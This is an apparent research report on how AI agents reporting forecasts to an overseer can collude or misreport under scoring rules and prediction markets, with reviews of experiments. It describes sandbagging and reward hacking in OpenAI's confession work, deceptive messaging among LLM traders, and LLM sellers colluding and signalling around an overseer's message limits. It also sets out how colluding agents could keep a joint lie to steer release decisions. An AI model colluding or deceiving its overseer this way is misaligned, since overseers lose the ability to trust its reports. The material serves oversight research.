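The proof uses the gap between an agent's score if there is a fault and its score if there is none. Some shared report gives the group the same total gap as its honest reports did. Because the rule is strictly proper, an onlooker who believed exactly that number would expect each agent to score more by reporting it than by reporting any other, and so would expect the group to gain. Since the total gap is unchanged, the group gains the same amount whether or not there is a fault, so that amount must be positive in both cases.

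Under the quadratic rule, the shared report that does this is the mean. Under the logarithmic rule, the inspectors must average their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives a shared report of 64.5% and a sure gain of 0.40.

The gain grows with the square of the disagreement. In Chun and Shachter's example, two agents that believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much from both reporting 50% as two agents that believe 40% and 60% do. Agents that agree have nothing to gain this way. If the inspectors shared their evidence and all came to believe 60%, reporting 60% would be honest. Copies of one model probably agree more often than different models do, so they have less to gain from arbitrage.

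Agents can also be part of a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts and submits the same report for everyone, but pays each person as if it had passed on their own forecast. The portal keeps the difference, which requires no knowledge of the question. A program that relayed AI agents' reports to the overseer could do the same.

### Scoring agents against one another

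Subtracting the other agents' average score removes the profit only if every agent is in the coalition. Suppose the 40% and 90% inspectors both report 65%, while the 50% inspector reports honestly. The pair would gain 0.25 if each agent were scored separately. The subtraction reduces their gain to 0.125, all of which comes out of the honest inspector's score. Hudson's zero-sum rule for conditional forecasts has the same weakness because it uses the same subtraction. Chun and Shachter show that in a large group, the coalition's total gain is highest when half the agents belong to it, because the profit comes from the agents left out.

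They also find arbitrage in market scoring rules, but only under conditions they call "rather strong". An outsider must trade before each colluder, and the outsiders must ignore what the colluders do. Suppose the 40% inspector trades first, an outsider then moves the price to 50% regardless, and the 90% inspector trades last. In an LMSR market with *b* at 100, if both colluders move the price to 71%, together they earn 33.7 more than they would by trading honestly, whatever the outcome. An outsider that learned anything from the price would respond differently to 71% than to 40%, and the profit would no longer be certain. If the colluders trade one after another with nobody in between, they have no arbitrage, because their total reward depends only on the prices before their first trade and after their last.

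### What the overseer loses

Even colluders with no wish to mislead can change the overseer's decision. In the earlier example of the forecasting tournament's formula, the inspector who reported 40% had the best record, and the formula combined the three honest reports into an estimate of 37%. If all three report 60%, the same formula gives 69%. An overseer that releases programs when the estimate is below 50% would release the software after the honest reports but hold it back after the joint ones.

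Collusion also hides disagreement that might have led the overseer to ask for more inspections. It makes track records useless, since all three inspectors get the same score. If the overseer scores each inspector separately, collusion also costs the overseer more.

Collusion doesn't harm the overseer's estimate if the overseer wants only the simple mean of the agents' honest forecasts and the colluders all report exactly that. Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) suggests that an overseer that expects collusion should choose the scoring rule to match the average it wants. It should use the quadratic rule for the mean and the logarithmic rule for an average of log-odds. Under each rule, the shared report that gives the colluders their largest guaranteed gain is the average the overseer was going to compute.

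But the colluders can choose other reports too. In the quadratic example, Neyman and Roughgarden find that any shared report from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees a profit. The overseer therefore can't infer the inspectors' beliefs, or even the mean of those beliefs, from the reports.

This range limits how far arbitrage alone can mislead the overseer. For any mean report, a group's total quadratic score is highest when all its members report the same number, so the limits apply to unequal reports too. The three inspectors cannot get the mean below 50% and still be sure of a profit. If all three reported 49%, they would gain 1.00 without a fault but lose 0.32 with one.

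### Rules without a sure profit

*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents several rules that prevent arbitrage, each with a drawback. One is strictly proper and works if agents can't report probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. But with five agents and reports limited to between 10% and 90%, its payments can reach about 10 trillion. Scaling them down leaves almost no reward for accuracy when the average report is near 50%.

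Another of their rules pays every agent the score of the median report. A coalition can change its reward only by moving the median, which lowers the total reward under at least one outcome. An agent never does worse by reporting honestly than by lying, and any lie does worse than honesty for some reports by the others. But all the agents receive the same payment, so the payments don't show which agents were accurate.

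Freeman and colleagues therefore add a payment for being on the right side of 50%. With three inspectors, each could receive 1 for being on the right side, plus a quarter of the median report's score. The median's share has to be small because, if it counted in full, inspectors that believed 100%, 100% and 0% could all report 50% and raise their total payment from 1 to 2.25 if there were no fault, and from 5 to 5.25 if there were one.

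Chun and Shachter had thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could prevent arbitrage completely. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. With *n* agents, agent *i* receives

*s*(*p*ᵢ) − (*n* − 1)²*s*(*m*ᵢ) + α*a*ᵢ,

where *s* is the quadratic score, *m*ᵢ is the mean of the other agents' reports, and *a*ᵢ is the average probability that the others gave to the actual outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the overseer must set α either below zero or to at least 4(*n* − 1)². Only the first term depends on the agent's own report, so honesty is still its best choice when it acts alone.

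The second term cancels the profit from averaging. If there is a fault and the three inspectors all switch to 60%, the sum of their first terms rises by 0.28. But the mean of the others' reports also becomes more accurate, so the penalties rise by 0.28 too. The group's total now depends only on the average of its reports. With the third term, moving this average in either direction lowers the total under one of the two outcomes.

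### The gain that remains

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule prevents a sure profit, but colluders can still raise their expected reward. With three agents, the rule penalises each agent for the others' accuracy four times as heavily as it rewards the agent's own, so the group can benefit when everyone is inaccurate. If all three believe the chance of a fault is 50% but report 100%, each expects to receive 1.5 more than if all had reported 50%. For comparison, an ordinary quadratic score ranges only from −1 to 1.

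The problem is worse when α is just below zero. Neyman points out that agents certain of an outcome would then do much better if they all reported the opposite. Three inspectors certain that there is a fault could each expect about 6 more by reporting 0%. They would lose if they were wrong, so this isn't arbitrage, but agents that are certain would not worry about that risk.

A large positive α removes the incentive to report the opposite, but creates one to exaggerate. With three agents and α at 16, the smallest positive value allowed, agents that all believe 70% could each expect 2.46 more by all reporting 100%. The rule also becomes unwieldy in large groups, since with thirty agents the accuracy of the others' mean counts 841 times as much as an agent's own score.

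Neyman also proves that colluders can divide such gains so that nobody expects to lose. If every member expects a joint misreport to raise the group's total, they can agree to pay each member what it would have earned by reporting honestly, plus an equal share of the change in the total.

### Does random pairing solve the problem?

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to remove this remaining gain. The overseer collects all the reports, pairs the agents at random, and gives each agent its own quadratic score minus its partner's. The two rewards in a pair always sum to zero, so the pair cannot raise its total. Edwards concludes that no coalition can expect to gain by misreporting.

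But the proof covers only collusion between two agents in the same pair. Suppose there are four agents, and two of them, which believe 40% and 90%, agree to report 65%. If the overseer pairs them with each other, their scores add up to zero, as they would with honest reports. If it pairs each with an outsider, their combined score is 0.25 higher than with honest reports, whether or not there is a fault, and the outsiders' scores stay the same. The colluders are in different pairs two-thirds of the time, so they gain 0.17 on average and never lose, which makes this arbitrage.

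Choosing the partner at random doesn't help because the partner's expected score is the average score of all the other agents. Before the draw, the rule is therefore equivalent to subtracting that average, and Chun and Shachter had already shown that this allows arbitrage by any coalition that leaves someone out.

Edwards also proposes arranging the agents in a random ring and subtracting from each agent's score the score of the agent behind it. The proof assumes that colluders sit next to one another, but they may not. The same two colluders again gain 0.17 on average, although they can lose in some seating orders.

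### The cost of a joint lie

Suppose *n* agents all believe the probability of a fault is *p* but want the overseer to see *q*. Because they agree, they can't gain from arbitrage, and lying can only reduce their expected reward. Under the logarithmic rule with payments multiplied by *b*, a single agent that believes *p* and reports *q* gives up *bD* in expected reward, where *D* is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the true belief and the lie. The same quantity determines a trader's expected profit in an LMSR market.

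The costs in the table are derived from the payment rules, not taken from published findings. The last two columns assume that the agents believe the probability is 90% but report 49% to get the program released, and that *b* is 100 where it applies.

| Mechanism | Group's expected loss | 3 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logarithmic scores | *nbD* | 115 | 1,153 |
| LMSR market | *bD* | 38 | 38 |
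| Zero-sum scores, everyone colludes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order-book market, everyone colludes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With separate scores, every agent reports the false number and takes the full loss. In an LMSR market, Hanson showed that the payments between successive traders cancel, so the group loses only the difference in payoff between ending at 90% and ending at 49%, regardless of how many members trade or in what order. Under a zero-sum rule or in an order-book market, one member's loss is another's gain, so the agents can keep trading with one another at 49 cents without the group losing anything.

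As with a lone manipulator, most of the group's cost in the LMSR market is forgone profit. If the overseer would release the program at the opening price, the agents could get it released by not trading at all. They could not stay silent in a poll that requires a number from everyone.

Adding agents protects the overseer only if the joint cost of lying rises faster than the joint benefit. Suppose the program's release is worth 2 to each agent. Three agents together would gain 6, which is less than the 38 they would lose in the LMSR market. Thirty would gain 60 for the same joint loss, so they would profit from lying. With separate scores, neither group would profit, because each agent would lose 38 and gain only 2.

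The advantage of separate scores comes from larger payments. Thirty scores with *b* at 100 expose the overseer to thirty times the possible loss of one LMSR market with the same *b*. If the overseer divided the payments by thirty to match the market's budget, the group would again lose 38 by lying together. The difference in budget matters when the rewards are money, but when they are training signals, giving thirty full-sized scores is little more of a burden for the overseer than giving one.

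### When only some of the agents collude

Colluding agents can split the misreporting needed to move a poll's average. To move the mean of *n* reports by *m*, *c* colluders with the same belief must each misreport by *nm*/*c*. Under the quadratic rule, with payments multiplied by *k*, their total expected loss is 2*kn*²*m*²/*c*. In a poll of thirty agents, no single agent can move the mean by 10 percentage points. Ten colluders can do it by each misreporting by 30 points, for a total expected loss of 1.8*k*. If all thirty collude, the total falls to 0.6*k*.

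Under zero-sum scores, agents lose nothing as a group if they all tell the same lie, but the liars expect to lose if even one agent stays honest. If 29 of 30 agents lie together and the last reports what all of them believe, together the liars expect to lose exactly what one agent would by telling that lie under a separate score, and the honest agent expects to gain that amount. In peer prediction, a deceptive majority could outscore honest agents, but here an audit settles the scores, so the honest agent expects to gain however many others lie. Its report may still have too little weight in the mean to change the decision.

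An honest outsider can do more in an LMSR market. If the colluders have pushed the price from 90% to 49%, an outsider that knows 90% is right expects to make 38 by moving it back. If the colluders then push it down again, they expect to lose another 38. In Hanson and Oprea's model (*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, 2009), greater uncertainty about what price a manipulator wants can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable.

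Traders outside the group still need a chance to trade, and whoever trades last sets the final price. If nine of ten traders collude and the overseer draws the order at random, the honest trader goes last only a tenth of the time. If it goes earlier, the group can wait until it has finished and then move the price.

A coalition in a market acts like one trader with several turns, so its members can bluff or delay even when each agent may trade only once. Take the two-part program that fails only if both parts are defective. If Alice must trade first and Bob second, and both are honest, she expects to make 21.6 and he expects to make 34.7. Now suppose Alice has an accomplice who knows nothing but trades after Bob. Alice can decline to trade and tell the accomplice what she found, and the accomplice can then trade on both her finding and Bob's. The pair now expects to make 34.7, and Bob only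 21.6. A rule of one trade per agent therefore prevents bluffing and delay only if the overseer can tell which agents are really separate. Keeping the order secret until each agent's turn would make it harder to choose the right accomplice.

Limits on each agent's money have the same weakness. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that traders with the same beliefs can move an LMSR price as far as one trader with their combined budget. With *b* at 100 and an opening price of 50%, one agent with $10 can raise the price only to 55%, but thirty such agents can raise it to 97.5%. In a market based on the quadratic rule, separate budgets don't always add up this way.

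To hold a false price in an order-book market, colluders must take the other side of outsiders' trades. Suppose an outsider has $10 and believes a claim is worth 90 cents, while the colluders want a price of 49 cents. They can sell the outsider about 20 claims at that price, for an expected loss of $8.37. Once the outsider has no money left, the colluders can keep trading with one another at 49 cents for free. The cost of the lie therefore depends on how much money honest traders have.

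### What holds a coalition together?

Arbitrage needs side payments, because if the three inspectors all report 60% and each keeps its own score, each expects to lose. The 40% inspector expects to lose 0.08, the 50% inspector 0.02 and the 90% inspector 0.18. Only the group as a whole is sure to gain 0.28, which its members must then divide.

Under Neyman's agreement, each inspector gets the score it would have earned by reporting honestly, plus a third of the group's gain. If the auditors find no fault, the inspector whose honest report is 90% scores 0.28 for reporting 60%, but must hand over 0.81 to the others. It would do better to break the agreement and keep its score, so the group needs some way to enforce the transfer.

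The inspectors must also be honest with one another about their beliefs. Chun and Shachter report, from Chun's doctoral thesis, that honesty inside the coalition is an equilibrium if the group uses the quadratic rule, shares the gain in proportion to the members' weights, and each member expects the others' average belief to equal its own. The last condition suits agents that trust the wisdom of crowds, but it fails when an agent knows its belief is unusual. If the 90% inspector knew that the others averaged 45%, it would do best to claim a belief of 100%, because greater disagreement increases the gain they share.

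AI agents may have no way to make these side payments, because an agent can't give another agent part of its training signal. It could return a favour on a later question, but the others would have to trust it. Market budgets are easier to transfer. In an order-book market, one agent can pay another by selling it a claim for less than it is worth. If the developers reward all the agents for their combined score, the agents need no side payments, because the training already gives each of them a share.

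A joint lie for an outside stake can be stable without side payments if every member is needed. Suppose three agents each believe the probability is 90% but report 49%, and each receives a separate logarithmic score with *b* at 100. An agent that switches to an honest 90% expects to score 38 more, but the mean report rises to 63% and the overseer holds the program back. If the release is worth 50 to each agent, none of them gains by switching.

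In a larger group, some members can defect without changing the decision. If thirty such agents all report 45%, each expects to lose 45. Any one of them could avoid this loss by reporting 90%, which would raise the mean only to 46.5%. Three could do this without changing the decision, but a fourth would change it. The coalition need not collapse completely, since after three defections each of the remaining 27 is needed to keep the decision unchanged, but the members have to agree on which three will defect. An overseer can make defection more attractive by using the median, which no single agent can move if all the others report the same number.

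Repeated dealings can replace a binding agreement. Suppose the same agents report on program after program, each release is worth *v* to every member, and lying costs each member *d* in expected score. One agent can defect without affecting the present decision, but the others will then report honestly from that point on. If an agent discounts each later round by γ, it does best to keep lying when

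γ*v* ≥ *d*.

With *v* at 50 and *d* at 45, γ must be at least 0.9. An agent that ignores later rewards, with γ at 0, would always defect. The threat also works only if the others find out about the defection. A market shows everyone that the price has moved, but if the overseer of a sealed poll keeps individual reports and scores private, the others might never learn who defected.

When scores are zero-sum, agents lose nothing as a group by lying together, but their agreement to lie is unstable. Edwards shows that if all the agents share a belief and all report some other number, each expects a reward of zero, and any one of them can expect more by switching to the truth. Each agent has the same incentive to defect as under separate scores, but a group that can enforce its agreement has no joint loss to make up.

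In some markets, the price can divide the profit between colluding traders, so they don't need to communicate or pay each other, as in the earlier example of Alice and Bob voting on the outcome. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) finds the same kind of collusion under a quadratic market scoring rule. In one example, the collusion occurs unless Alice thinks Bob is more than about 95% likely to stay out of the market.

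All these arguments about defection rest on the assumption that one agent can change its report while the others keep theirs. This is reasonable for people or for models built by different developers, but weaker for identical copies of one model that see the same evidence, because whatever reasoning leads one copy to defect is likely to lead the others to defect too. A copy that understood this would compare everyone lying with everyone being honest. If the release is worth more to each copy than the score it gives up by lying, the group can keep up the lie without an agreement, a payment or a threat.

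## How have AI models behaved when scored and when trading?

The most direct evidence that language models respond to scoring rules comes from using those rules to train them.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also made the model state its confidence in its answer, and added a Brier penalty to the reward. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model receives

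*c* − (*q* − *c*)².

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right. Its expected reward is then *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favours both giving the best answer and stating confidence honestly.

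The penalty alone would not do this. A model that is 70% sure of its best answer would expect a score of −0.21 for giving that answer and stating 70% confidence, but zero for giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The problem is the same as with the agent that steered the overseer towards the more predictable repair, because the model chooses the answer it will be scored on. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, invite this trick, particularly from larger models.

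Adding a reward for correct answers doesn't always solve the problem. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier penalty, a model less than about 65% sure of its best answer would still score higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong one. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper rules only if the scores are bounded.

The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on mathematics problems. The table compares the new reward with the usual one. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's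 stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Test questions | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, new reward | Calibration error, usual reward | Calibration error, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| Other subjects, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 46 | 21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Other subjects, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |

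Accuracy hardly changed, so there is no sign that the model learned to give wrong answers on purpose. Under the usual reward, the model's calibration errors were about what it would get by always claiming complete certainty. On HotpotQA, for instance, it was wrong 37% of the time and its calibration error was 37 points. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward made the confidence more informative and better calibrated.

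The reward affected calibration much more than the instructions did. When the researchers prompted the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 9 points even when they told it to skip that analysis.

But an error of 21 points on unfamiliar subjects is still large. On such questions, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. This can't happen in an LMSR market, where prices always add up to 1. An overseer whose questions differ from the training questions would need to check calibration again.

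These results are also better evidence about calibration than about honesty. The model had no reason to mislead anyone, and nobody knew what it believed before training. It may have learned to estimate how often it is right, or to report an estimate it could already make, and the scores would look the same either way.

Later work has kept the general approach but changed the target. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a similar Qwen model with a reward based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It compares this reward with one based on the Brier score alone. A Brier-only reward is safe only if the model can't improve its score by choosing a worse answer.

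### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

A model's account of its own conduct is harder to score, because the overseer may not know whether the model cut corners. If it did know, it could penalise the model directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need this knowledge. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession", which lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. Another model judges the confession for honesty. That judgment never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for the admission.

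In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then didn't confess 4.4% of the time on average. OpenAI says almost all of these cases happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

The confession reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it depends on what convinces the judge, who may be wrong. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it does best to cheat. A false confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model could instead confess truthfully and show exactly how it cheated. If that evidence would convince the judge more than half the time, the model does better to confess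 truthfully.

OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting. A model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put the required word count after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at detecting when the main answers broke the rules. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

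A miscounted sentence is easy to demonstrate, which favours honesty. But an overseer would most need a confession for faults that are hard to spot, such as a subtle one that a model has hidden in a program, and there the model can do better by staying quiet. This would happen if, for example, the judge would miss the fault 99% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation 5% of the time.

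One of Barak and colleagues' tests comes closer to this case. To test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, they told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of their tests, training made the model more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, but in this one the confessions appeared to get worse. Most of the inadequate confessions were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit.

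Separating the two rewards also protects the model only during training. If an overseer uses confessions to decide whether to release a program, an agent that wants the program released has an interest in what it confesses beyond the reward for confessing.

### Three traders and a puzzle

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tests how models trade with one another, without training them. Its author, the economist Spyros Galanis, gave each of three models a notional £1,000 to trade in an LMSR market with *b* set to 100, and told it to maximise its profit. The models traded a claim that paid 1 if a company met its profit target, which depended on whether sales had been high in three countries. Each country had an independent 50% chance of high sales.

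The traders' combined information was always enough to answer the question, and every claim was separable, so rational traders should have found the right answer in all four versions. The versions differed in how much the traders had to infer from one another.

| Difficulty | What each trader knew | Condition for the claim to pay | Countries with high sales | Median probability on the right answer |
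|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two high | Three | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | One country | All three high | Two | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | One country | All three high | Three | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two countries | Exactly two high | Three | 0.50 |

In the hard version, the first trader knows that sales were high in its country, so it should move the price to 25%. The second can infer this from the price and should move it to 50%. The third can then infer that sales were high everywhere and should move the price to 100%.

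In the very hard version, traders must also learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees high sales in countries B and C, so the claim pays only if sales were low in country A, and the trader correctly leaves the price at 50%. The others can infer that sales were not low in both B and C, because the first trader would then have moved the price to zero. The second trader sees high sales in A and C and also leaves the price at 50%. If sales had been low in C, it would have known that they were high in B and would have moved the price to 100%. The third trader can therefore infer that sales were high in C. It has already seen high sales in A and B, so it knows the claim is worthless.

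Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models formed twelve teams, eight of which consisted of three copies of one model. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and one trader acted per round in a fixed order. The prompts included calculations of how far various trades would move the price, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain the failures. Galanis compares the results with human experiments, in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

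Some markets were far less accurate than the median. In the very hard version, 30% of markets ended with a price more than 90 points from the truth. Teams with higher scores on a general index of AI capability had fewer of these large errors, but their median market was no more accurate.

### What newer models changed

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, a market counts as right if its final price was within 10 points of the truth, and as confidently wrong if it was more than 90 points away.

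| Difficulty | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The newer models solved every medium market but did no better on the very hard version. On that version, 66% of their markets ended near 50% rather than confidently wrong, compared with 38% in January. An overseer would prefer a price of 50% to a confident mistake, but would learn nothing from that price. In the hard version, the newer models were confidently wrong slightly more often (18.8%) than the four most capable January teams (16.0%).

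Each version had only one true answer, which is a weakness of the design. Less capable January teams drifted towards a price of about 75% in both the hard and very hard versions, although the claim paid out only in the hard version. Some of their apparent success in that version was therefore probably luck. Several true answers for each version would have made this easier to detect.

The models also traded badly. The January traders lost an average of £46 each, although rational traders would have made a profit on average in every place in the trading order. Only those that traded third made money. In Arora and Malpani's *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, traded against recorded prices from four events on Kalshi and lost 2.8% of its money. A program that traded at random lost 0.1%, mainly because it traded much less. These results aren't evidence of dishonesty, but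 they suggest that an overseer shouldn't use profits from a few markets to judge whether an agent reports what it believes.

### What the traders told one another

In about half of Galanis's markets, traders could post public messages with their trades. Messages made no detectable difference to accuracy, though the experiment was large enough to detect quite a small effect. Galanis had predicted this because rational traders would find the right answer with or without messages, but the models often failed to find it. In the very hard version, the third trader needed to know only whether sales had been high in C, and either of the first two traders could have told it. The lack of an effect therefore suggests that traders kept quiet, or that the others didn't believe or use what they said.

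Galanis found signs that the traders withheld information. Each trader also wrote a private note that only it could read in later rounds. These notes averaged 83.5 words and public messages averaged 40, but this is weak evidence because people also write longer notes than announcements. Stronger evidence comes from the content of the public messages, which Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash sort by whether they truthfully revealed the trader's information, withheld it, or stated the opposite. The odds of a message falling into a more deceptive category were about 2.5 to 4 times as high in the three harder versions as in the easy one. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models that had traded, so it may have misread some messages in the same way as the traders.

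The models seem to have been more honest in their trades than in their messages, at least in the easier versions, where the more capable teams kept prices close to those that honest, myopic traders would have set. Much of the secrecy in their messages was therefore pointless. In the easy version, for example, a first trader that moves the price to 75% reveals that sales were high in its country, whatever it writes in its message.

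Traders in half of the markets were told to maximise their profit over all rounds and consider how their trades would affect other traders' beliefs. The rest were told to consider only the current round. The choice of instructions made no significant difference to accuracy or to deception in messages. This result is most informative in the very hard version, where the experiment could have detected a moderate improvement in the typical market, whereas in the hard version it might have missed even a complete correction.

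The traders behaved as if timing mattered, but they timed their honesty badly. They were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. A trader that reveals its information in round 6 of nine may lose a later profit. The first and second traders were little or no more honest on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. This is weaker evidence of poor planning, because they also had nothing to gain from honesty by then. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belonged to the third trader, so the pattern may partly reflect its position.

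Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets with the January models and told them the main results of the first wave, including that public messages had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy did not improve, but the odds of a more deceptive message rose about 2.4-fold, and the gap in length between private notes and public messages grew by 15 words.

### A market maker that listens to arguments

People can also use a market to question a single powerful model. *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 proposal by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes training one model to predict what a human would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model would earn reward for finding arguments that changed the prediction. Hubinger hoped the prediction would settle once no further argument could change it.

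Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version in *From Competition to Coordination*. The market maker gives a probability and its reasons, and a trader, which is another copy of the same model, argues for whatever would shift that probability most. The market maker then reconsiders. They repeat this until the last three probabilities are within 20 percentage points of one another or the market maker has given ten. No human takes part, and neither model receives any payment or training, so the trader is only following its instructions.

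Gho and colleagues compared the market maker's first and last answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. On average, Qwen models' accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, while GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four of the sets and lost 1 point on the fifth. Two of the five GPT models, both open-weight, became less accurate on four of the sets. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trader's arguments, because a model may improve its answer just by thinking again.

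These results are relevant to accuracy but hardly at all to honesty. A market scoring rule pays a trader for moving the price towards the outcome, while Gho and colleagues' trader has the task of moving it in either direction. Suppose the market maker puts the chance of a software fault at 40%. A trader that could argue it up to 90% or down to 10% would choose 90%, because that is the larger shift, even if it believed the software was sound. In an LMSR market with *b* at 100, the trader would lose 179 on that move if there was no fault. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that their trader has an incentive to make deceptive arguments, and that they did not test how well the method handles them.

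### Giving the same information to a poll

In the training experiments, Damani and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by rewarding it, but they couldn't check its reports against what it believed. Galanis chose what each trader in the markets knew, so anyone can compare a trader's messages with its information. But Galanis only told the traders to seek profit, and training a model on actual profits might make it much better at bluffing. None of these experiments gave a model an outside stake in the overseer's estimate.

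If honest agents were polled with the information that Galanis gave the traders, all three would report 25% in the hard version. The mean would be a poor estimate, but an overseer that knew the set-up could work out the right answer. An agent that had seen low sales would have reported 0%, so three reports of 25% imply that sales were high everywhere and the claim pays. The same kind of inference gives the right answer in the easy and medium versions, and the agents don't need to reason about one another in any of the three.

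In the very hard version, one round of sealed reports would mislead the overseer. All three agents would report 50%, which rules out low sales in more than one country. Three of the four remaining combinations would make the claim pay, so the overseer would give a worthless claim a 75% chance of paying. A second round would fix this. If the overseer showed everyone the first reports and asked again, all three agents would repeat 50%. If sales had been low in one country, the two agents that could see this would have switched to 100%, so the overseer could infer that sales were high in all three.

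In both cases, a poll shifts much of the reasoning from the agents to the overseer, who must know what kind of information each agent has. The calculation also assumes that the agents report honestly. None of these experiments put the same models in both a market and a poll with private information and a reason to lie. A new experiment could do this by adapting Galanis's design. It would also collect sealed reports on the same questions, score them with the logarithmic rule, and offer one agent a bonus, in both the market and the poll, if the final estimate is high.

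## Do AI models collude or make the same mistakes?

Most of the evidence on collusion between AI models comes from simulated markets for goods, where sellers gain if they all keep their prices high. These experiments test whether models will give up a quick profit for a joint one without being told to, though they don't involve forecasting.

### Sellers who can talk to one another

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an order-book market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post one price for one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade's price halfway between the two. The researchers told every agent to maximise its company's profit. In the basic version, the sellers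 were copies of GPT-4.1 and could send one another a message each round. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

A second model read the sellers' private reasoning and rated it for signs of coordination. Sellers that could exchange messages got significantly higher ratings. They also asked higher prices, and their prices became more similar over time.

The researchers also tried two kinds of outside pressure. In one version, an overseer read the messages, and the prompt warned sellers that they would lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer found clear collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters. In the other, a note from the company's chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that did not maintain healthy profit margins.

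| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would clear this market, so an average of $90.52 is weak evidence of collusion. The sellers' reasoning and the narrowing of their asking prices are better evidence.

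Collusion also seems to have paid badly. Five sellers trading every round at $90 would have made $1,500 between them. The table's figures imply that sellers made about 80 of a possible 150 trades per session without messages, and about 43 with them. Sellers that held out for high prices lost sales, but profits varied so much between sessions that the difference in profit could be due to chance.

The overseer reduced both prices and coordination, but some sellers kept signalling with single characters, such as a downward arrow. When the chief executive also demanded high margins, the overseer barely affected prices. In that case, the sellers may have been obeying the chief executive more than colluding, since each had its own reason to keep its price up.

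GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, which cut their prices more readily to make a sale. Mixing the models did not clearly hurt the sellers. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers earned at least as much as either single-model group and traded at prices between theirs.

### Collusion without messages

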